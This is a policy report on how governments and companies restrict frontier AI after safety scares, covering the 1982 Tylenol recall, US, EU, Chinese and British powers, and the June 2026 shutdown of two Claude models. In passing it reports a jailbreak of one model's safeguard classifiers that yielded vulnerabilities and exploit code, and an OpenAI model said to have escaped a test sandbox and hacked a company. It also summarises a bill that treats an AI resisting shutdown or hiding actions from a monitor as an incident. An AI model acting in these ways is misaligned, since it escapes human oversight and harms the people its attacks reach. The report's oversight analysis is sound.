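# Who sets the limits on frontier AI after a safety scare: governments or companies?

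## What counts as a safety scare, and what does setting the limits mean?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or help plan a laboratory experiment. Its makers do not know in advance everything it can do. When a model like this causes alarm, somebody has to decide whether it stays in use, and on what terms. Sometimes the company that built it decides, sometimes a government does, and quite often both are involved.

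The set of frontier models changes as new ones appear, so any definition needs a threshold that moves. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, says in *Our mission* that a model is frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. Laws, however, most often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the think tank Third Way.

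Few companies can build a frontier model. In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Each had to show that it had the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Membership is voluntary, and xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, but a full list would still be short.

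### Where a limit can fall

A limit is a restriction on training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it, or on who may use it and how. These stages happen in sequence, and a limit on one may leave the others unaffected.

The first stage is training, when the developer runs large amounts of data through the model on specialised chips, often for months. A limit here might mean postponing the run or capping its size. The second stage is internal use, when the company's staff use the finished model, perhaps for research or writing code, before outsiders have access and sometimes before they know it exists. The third is release. The company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. If it sells access, it can also choose its customers, for instance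 by admitting only vetted security firms or by excluding users in certain countries. The last stage is withdrawal, as happened to two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026. Withdrawal works well when the model runs only on the company's own servers, but is much less effective once other people have downloaded the weights.

"The company restricted the model" can describe very different things. For example, a developer that delays a release while its own staff keep using the model has restricted only the public's access.

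### Three kinds of scare

A safety scare is a publicly known event or finding that makes people believe a technology may cause serious harm, whether or not harm has occurred. The definition is based on public belief because that belief creates pressure to act. A danger known only to a company's engineers creates no outside pressure, even though it may be worse than any the public knows about.

A safety scare can begin with actual harm, a near miss, or the discovery of a dangerous capability. When people have died or lost money, the argument is about the cause. After a near miss, when luck or a late intervention prevented the damage, people argue about how close it came. In the third kind of scare, a test or demonstration shows that a technology could do something dangerous, although nobody has yet used it that way. Almost everything is then open to dispute, including whether the danger is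 real, and the developer often holds most of the evidence. A government that wants to act on a discovered capability therefore depends on the company's information far more than it would after a disaster, which leaves physical evidence to examine.

### Why "government or company" is more than one choice

Two decisions usually follow a scare, and different people may make them. The first response is the first restriction imposed after the scare, usually within hours to weeks. The standing rule is a requirement, in law or in industry practice, that remains once the scare has passed. For example, a company can pull a product within days, while a ministry spends the next year writing the conditions for selling it again. The company then makes the first response and the government makes the standing rule, so looking at only one of them would give a misleading answer about who sets the limits.

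It can also be unclear who set a limit when a government makes an informal request instead of issuing a binding order. The law penalises a company for disobeying a binding order, such as the orders by which aviation regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. An informal request has no legal force of its own, but refusing may hurt the company if the official making the request also awards contracts or grants licences. A company that complies may describe the step as voluntary in its press release, which is legally correct, but it would be odd to say that the company alone had decided.

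Five questions help to keep these things apart in any episode:

1. Who found the danger?
2. Who acted first?
3. Under what authority: a binding order, an informal request, or the company's own choice?
4. How long did the limit last?
5. Who wrote the standing rule, if anyone did?

### The Tylenol poisonings of 1982

The Tylenol case is useful to practise on because it is well documented and people usually remember it as a story about one responsible company. In the last days of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area took cyanide-laced capsules of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a common painkiller, and died. The police never identified the person who had apparently taken bottles from shop shelves, poisoned some of the capsules and put the bottles back. McNeil Consumer Products, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made Tylenol.

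Local people found the danger. Three members of one family had collapsed after taking Tylenol, and a 12-year-old girl had died a few miles away. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) recounts how emergency crews connected the cases and investigators then examined the bottles in both homes. Thomas Moore's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982), published in Fortune that November, reports that Johnson & Johnson's headquarters learned of it on the morning of 30 September, after a Chicago newspaper reporter rang with questions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, heard the same day.

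Several parties then acted almost at once. Two weeks later, FDA commissioner Arthur Hull Hayes gave Congress a chronology, preserved in a bill file of the Alaska State Legislature (1983). By his account, McNeil immediately issued a nationwide recall of the production lot linked to the first deaths. On 1 October it recalled a second lot and withdrew all Extra-Strength capsules from greater Chicago. Hayes dated the FDA's first public warning to 30 September. But *Poison Madness in the Midwest*, a report in Time from that period, said that police cars broadcast warnings through the streets on the Thursday and that the FDA "belatedly" advised consumers on the Friday. By then, Time reported, the capsules were almost impossible to find in the area, and two retail chains, Jewel and Walgreen, had cleared their own shelves. The city of Chicago went further than McNeil and banned the sale of every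 Tylenol product. The Chicago History Museum credits Mayor Jane Byrne with clearing the shops of Tylenol within 48 hours of the laboratory results.

Even the first response came from both a company and a government. The manufacturer was the first to withdraw the product nationwide, but only particular lots. The city government ordered the broadest restriction within Chicago.

Johnson & Johnson made its famous decision to recall Tylenol nationwide several days later. On Monday 4 October its chairman, James Burke, went to Washington and argued for recalling all Extra-Strength capsules nationally. Moore reports that both the FBI and the FDA advised him against it. The FBI feared that a recall would show the poisoner he could bring down a large corporation, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. That evening the FDA learned that a man in Oroville, California, had fallen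 ill after taking Tylenol, and his capsules turned out to contain strychnine. On Tuesday the FDA changed its mind, and the company recalled all Tylenol capsules in the country, some 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million.

Nobody could have ordered the company to do so under federal drug law. As late as 2010, the FDA could order recalls of infant formula, medical devices, human tissue products and tobacco, but it could only request recalls of ordinary medicines, according to legislative attorney Vanessa Burrows in *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (2010). In this case, the FDA at first asked for less than the company wanted to do, even though the agency was telling the public not to take the capsules.

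The story of the reluctant officials comes from Burke himself, and Hayes did not mention it in his testimony. The company also had strong commercial reasons for a dramatic gesture. Tylenol sales initially fell by 80 per cent, and Burke worried about damage to the Johnson & Johnson name on other products. He conceded that the company's size had made the choice easier, and that if Tylenol had been a separate company "the decisions would have been much tougher." The recall also involved no admission of fault, since the poison had entered the capsules after they left the factory. In the company's surveys, 87 per cent of Tylenol users said that the maker was not to blame. A firm whose own design had killed people would have faced a harder decision. Still, it is fairly clear that the national recall was the company's own choice.

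It was also brief. By November Johnson & Johnson was bringing the capsules back in a new package with three seals. The change in packaging lasted, and the company was one of several parties with a say in it.

In the first week of October Hayes suggested that the Proprietary Association, the trade body for makers of nonprescription drugs, set up a task force on product security. That same week Richard Schweiker, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, told the FDA to start drafting a regulation. A committee of industry experts worked out a standard under which every package should have an indicator or barrier that would show buyers visible evidence of tampering, and a label describing that feature. The association's board recommended on 14 October that the FDA adopt the standard. The final rule appeared on 5 November, five weeks after the first warnings, and its definition of a tamper-resistant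 package followed the recommendation closely. In *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994), the FDA acknowledged that the experts' recommendations "formed the basis" of its approach.

The FDA could move this fast because it did not need a new law from Congress. It relied on its existing authority over good manufacturing practice, which it had never before used against deliberate tampering. The agency praised the industry's voluntary efforts but would not leave the matter to the industry. In the text of the rule, preserved in the same Alaska State Legislature file, it argued that tampering threatened more than one manufacturer's products and that, with public health at stake, it had to make sure every manufacturer acted.

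Perhaps more surprisingly, the manufacturers agreed. Two days before the rule came out, Johnson & Johnson's *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982) called a uniform federal regulation necessary "to restore consumer confidence" and to give the industry a rational framework for selling nationwide. The second reason matters as much as the first, because the alternative to a federal rule was a patchwork of local ones. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had passed an ordinance on 4 October requiring sealed containers, and other places were considering their own. The FDA's regulation expressly overrode any state or local packaging requirement that differed from it.

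The new packaging was also fairly cheap. Valerie Hamm's master's thesis, *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (1983), quotes the FDA's estimate that it would cost the whole industry $20 million to $40 million a year, at one or two cents a package. The recall alone cost Johnson & Johnson about $100 million before tax, more than the FDA expected all manufacturers together to spend on the new packaging in two years. Hamm's survey found that drug companies' costs per package had risen by less than the prices their customers paid. A company that already planned to seal its bottles had little to lose from a law that made its competitors do the same.

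So the industry drafted much of the standard, and the government gave it legal force, set the deadlines and extended it to mouthwashes and some other cosmetics. The rule took effect in stages between February 1983 and February 1984 and stayed in force long after the scare. The FDA tightened it in 1989, after poisoned capsules killed three more people in 1986, and amended it again in its final rule of the same title (1998).

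The strictest lasting limit on hollow capsules was voluntary and applied only to Johnson & Johnson. After a copycat poisoning in New York State in 1986, the company replaced its hollow capsules with solid "caplets," according to HeinOnline. The FDA considered banning hollow capsules for all nonprescription drugs after two more deaths in 1991. By its count, every known death from contaminated nonprescription drugs had involved them. The manufacturers' trade association opposed a ban, and the agency tentatively decided to require seals on the capsules instead, partly because some medicines work only in that form.

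Congress was the last to act. The Federal Anti-Tampering Act dates from 13 October 1983, more than a year after the deaths that prompted it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tampering With Consumer Products*. An earlier version failed because it was part of a larger crime bill that President Reagan declined to sign. The *Federal Anti-Tampering Act* provides for up to ten years in prison for an attempt and up to life if someone dies. It applies to people who tamper with products and places no duty on the companies that make them. The companies' obligations were still the ones that the FDA and the industry had worked out together in five weeks.

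## What powers do governments have to stop or restrict a frontier model?

No American agency has the kind of standing authority over frontier models that let the FDA write its packaging rule in five weeks. As of December 2026, a developer in the United States doesn't need permission to train or release one, and officials who want to stop a release have to use a power from another field of law, usually export control. The European Commission and the Chinese authorities can order a model off their own markets. None of the laws below gives any government a clear power to halt a training run.

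| Power | Who uses it | Trigger | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | NSA and other agencies | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | No. Developers may offer early access |
| Export controls (US) | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy | It can bar foreign access, which may force a full withdrawal |
| Defense Production Act (US) | President | Needs of national defence | Untested. Officials have used it to demand information |
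| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 (US states) | State authorities | Size of model and developer | No. They require publication and reporting |
| AI Act (EU) | European Commission | Breach of duties, or serious systemic risk | Yes, within the EU |
| Generative AI measures (China) | Cyberspace regulator | Offering a service to the public | Yes, within mainland China |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only if a statute already lets the president do so, and this one imposes none. Most of it concerns defending government networks and prosecuting hackers who use AI. Only section 3 deals with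 releasing frontier models. It gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to act.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so as the clause is worded, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify.

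In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Liu would have research centres that work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, while the agencies kept the final decision. That would add time and cost, though the centres already have the secure facilities and technical staff.

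Section 3(b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will receive the model early. The 30-day period comes before release to these partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The public launch could therefore come much more than a month after the government first sees the model. The clause does not give the government a veto when the period ends. The order also contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish some.

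Under section 3(c), nobody may read section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Even without section 3(c), a true licensing scheme would probably need an act of Congress, because American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of that size.

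On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls this a stark contradiction of section 3(c). That is a fair description of the policy, but the controls and section 3(c) are legally compatible because Commerce was not acting under section 3.

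### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether that text was final.

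Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They say it covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

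The limit on employees applies to internal use, but it is voluntary and comes late, since a company that submits a nearly finished model may already have been using it for research for months.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Since nobody can recall published weights, a review of an open model has to come before publication to make much difference. The framework reportedly leaves such models out and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The exclusion may make sense on other grounds, since Washington wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, but it means the government reviews only the models that a company could still withdraw after release.

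The government had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown, including which models the text covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the names of the participating companies and the scheme's legal authority, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

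The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as "voluntary in form" but with mandatory implications. The Center for American Progress goes further and calls the arrangement licensing. Its best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration had given what Axios called a green light. In the statements that the Center quotes, OpenAI mentions a request but no threat, so the evidence of coercion is circumstantial. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose two products, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. It complied without any official having to cite a law that required it to.

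### Export controls and the Defense Production Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, for reasons of national security or foreign policy, require a licence to export listed items. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a general rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency in court, which makes it one of the fastest powers a president can use.

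Congress wrote export control law for goods and technical data that cross a border, and it fits AI models awkwardly. Sending a model's weights to a foreign company is an export. It is less clear whether letting a foreign customer query a model on an American server counts, since the customer receives only the model's answers. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a restriction can affect a developer's own engineers. The law does not forbid sales to Americans, but a restriction can still cut off their access, because a company that cannot reliably tell its American users from others may have to shut the model off for everyone.

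The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers and to supply information about the industrial base. President Biden used the second power in 2023, when he ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No president has used the Act to prevent a model's release, and a law meant to increase the supply of things the military needs would be a strange basis for doing so. Most of its powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

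The government can also hurt a company by withholding its business. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after a dispute about military uses of its models, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A company with this designation loses government business, but the designation doesn't restrict what it can release.

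### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three state laws for frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

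New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is broadly similar. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

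None of the three requires a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model. New York came close with the bill its legislature passed in 2025, which would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

California's SB 53 does affect releases indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law. If the framework promises not to release a model with some dangerous ability until certain safeguards are in place, the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks that promise. But the company writes the promise and may change it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company with revenue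 above $500 million. The states mostly gain information, some of which would reach officials within days of an incident that a developer might otherwise have kept to itself.

### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest power in any Western law to take a frontier model off the market. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk," who must test the models, reduce the risks they find, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk.

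The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 then lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article uses the word "request," but it counts as a binding order here because a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

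The Commission's power covers only the European market, so a company could comply by leaving Europe and continuing to sell elsewhere. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They may learn this during training, but the Commission cannot forbid them to finish the run. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance. There appears to be no public case so far of the Commission fining a developer of a general-purpose model or making it withdraw one under these articles. The articles have been enforceable for only four months, and the Commission may well prefer to negotiate, since the Act lets it first open a structured dialogue with the developer and then make the developer's commitments binding.

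Britain has no equivalent power. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release only because developers agree to it. It cannot require developers to hand over a model or delay a release. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed a cybersecurity bill amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, Computer Weekly reported. Sobel's supporters argued that a country is not sovereign over AI if it cannot cut off a model that threatens its national security.

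Chinese officials have more direct control over release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The measures mainly regulate what a chatbot tells its users. They exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they too do not cover training or internal use, even of a model with strong hacking abilities.

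### Proposals for an emergency power

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million. They would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the technical means to cut off users or shut a system down.

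After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that a "covered incident" had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Covered incidents could include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. They could also include conduct that harms nobody, such as interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down or hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the Secretary's failure to answer within five days would count as a refusal. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

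*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a way to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm." But the bill's emergency power begins only after an incident. If a test showed that a model could cause such harm but had not yet done so, the Secretary would have no power to act. That was roughly the situation with Mythos in April. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing from its definition of an incident. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the bill as a response to an OpenAI model that broke out of a testing sandbox and hacked another company. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the testing exemption covers at least the start of that episode.

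The Next Web's own objection is that the Trump administration would control the shutdown power. It is already in court with one developer and might find a reason to shut that developer down. The Center for American Progress shares this worry but accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and concedes that another administration might have treated Mythos in the same way. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override, and to apply those checks whatever law the administration relies on. This seems the stronger position, because presidents have already found a way to restrict models through export control, which has fewer checks than the power the Center proposes.

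### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far broader bill on 3 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. It is the only proposal here that would stop training. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* reports that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Congress has not passed the bill.

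The bill's sponsors argue in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, that companies are trying to build machines that humans cannot control. If they are right, waiting for an incident before acting is a mistake, because the first serious one might be irreversible. Unlike any power over release, a ban on development addresses that problem.

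The main difficulty with the bill is its definition of superintelligence, which also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level. Models in 2026 already outperform most people at a wide range of intellectual work, so the ban could apply to them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) makes this objection in its title. The same article reports that Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Another problem is that an American pause would begin before any other country had signed the international agreements that the bill would direct the United States to seek.

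### Should federal law override the states?

The remaining dispute is over who in the United States should write the standing rule. Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, as the FDA's packaging rule displaced local ones in 1982. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against what he called a "patchwork" of state AI laws, targeting those he considered burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by order. The order told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would pre-empt them, Morrison Foerster explains. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

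In early June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also impose federal duties on frontier developers and write the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft's wording could displace all three state frontier laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under one national standard, with heavier duties for larger developers.

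In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argues that developers need clear rules and that Congress can protect the public without holding back innovation. His argument has some merit. A frontier model is the same product in California and New York, and three deadlines for reporting the same incident would not make anyone safer. National security is also a federal responsibility, and a state government cannot easily judge a classified hacking test.

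The objection is that the country may get too little in exchange. The state laws are the only American statutes that place standing safety duties on frontier developers. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it as written, preferring a version that would override less state law and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers. Pre-emption is easiest to justify when the federal rule is at least as strong as the rules it replaces, as it was for medicine bottles. Suspending the state laws for three years would be a bad trade if the new federal duties turned out to be weaker, particularly since neither Congress nor the states have yet given anyone a statutory power to hold back a dangerous model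 before its release.

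## Who decided when two Claude models were taken offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time, using export control law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The Commerce Department barred only foreign nationals from using them, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

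### From release to shutdown

Fable and Mythos, both released on Tuesday 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos had fewer, and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use Anthropic's best hacking model for defence. Much of Fable's protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic made them over-cautious so that a user who slipped past them would usually get only something probably harmless anyway.

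Officials knew the launch was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times and the government did not object. Officials remember giving Anthropic more of a warning. Several sources told FOX Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the government had called this release the first test case for Executive Order 14409, then a week old.

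Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to the earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it cut off a global telecoms company as soon as the government asked. But *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials had by then threatened export controls. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly urging the White House to impose them even before Fable came out, so some officials already had export controls in mind when news of a jailbreak arrived.

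Amazon researchers testing Fable found a prompting method that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. The discovery was awkward for Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire.

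Accounts differ on how the report reached the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. However, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who says that the company was answering a government request for feedback. If so, the government had used a private company's researchers to look for problems with Fable. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

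On Friday morning Bessent met with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and others. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof." Anthropic says officials called at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An administration official says the two sides had already been talking for hours. The two sides also disagree about whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was away at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false." Amodei joined three calls that day and argued that the bypass was a specific one that left the rest of the safeguards intact, but he did not persuade Bessent and Cairncross.

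The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### The legal basis for the order

The order was an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used these private notices fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and those among the company's own engineers.

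Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

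Both provisions fit the order badly. The first covers a short list of countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer. The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. The second provision is in a section that also sets out an interagency process and public notice, and members of Congress soon asked whether the department had skipped both.

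The larger novelty was treating use of a model as an export. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the department already had that power.

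The government could respond in two ways. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that some of a model's outputs could themselves be controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain equipment and software, possibly including tools for cyberattacks. The second response is that access to a model gives away its technology bit by bit through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies.

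Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds neither argument convincing. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. As for distillation, the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The essay's reasoning is stronger here. The order was easier to justify for foreign employees who could handle the weights directly, because the weights are the technology, but those employees were a tiny fraction of the people it cut off.

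Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework "facially plausible," but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground."

No court seems to have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and invoked the legal protection for "informational materials." There appears to be no public ruling. The department dropped the controls a week after the filing, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

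### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

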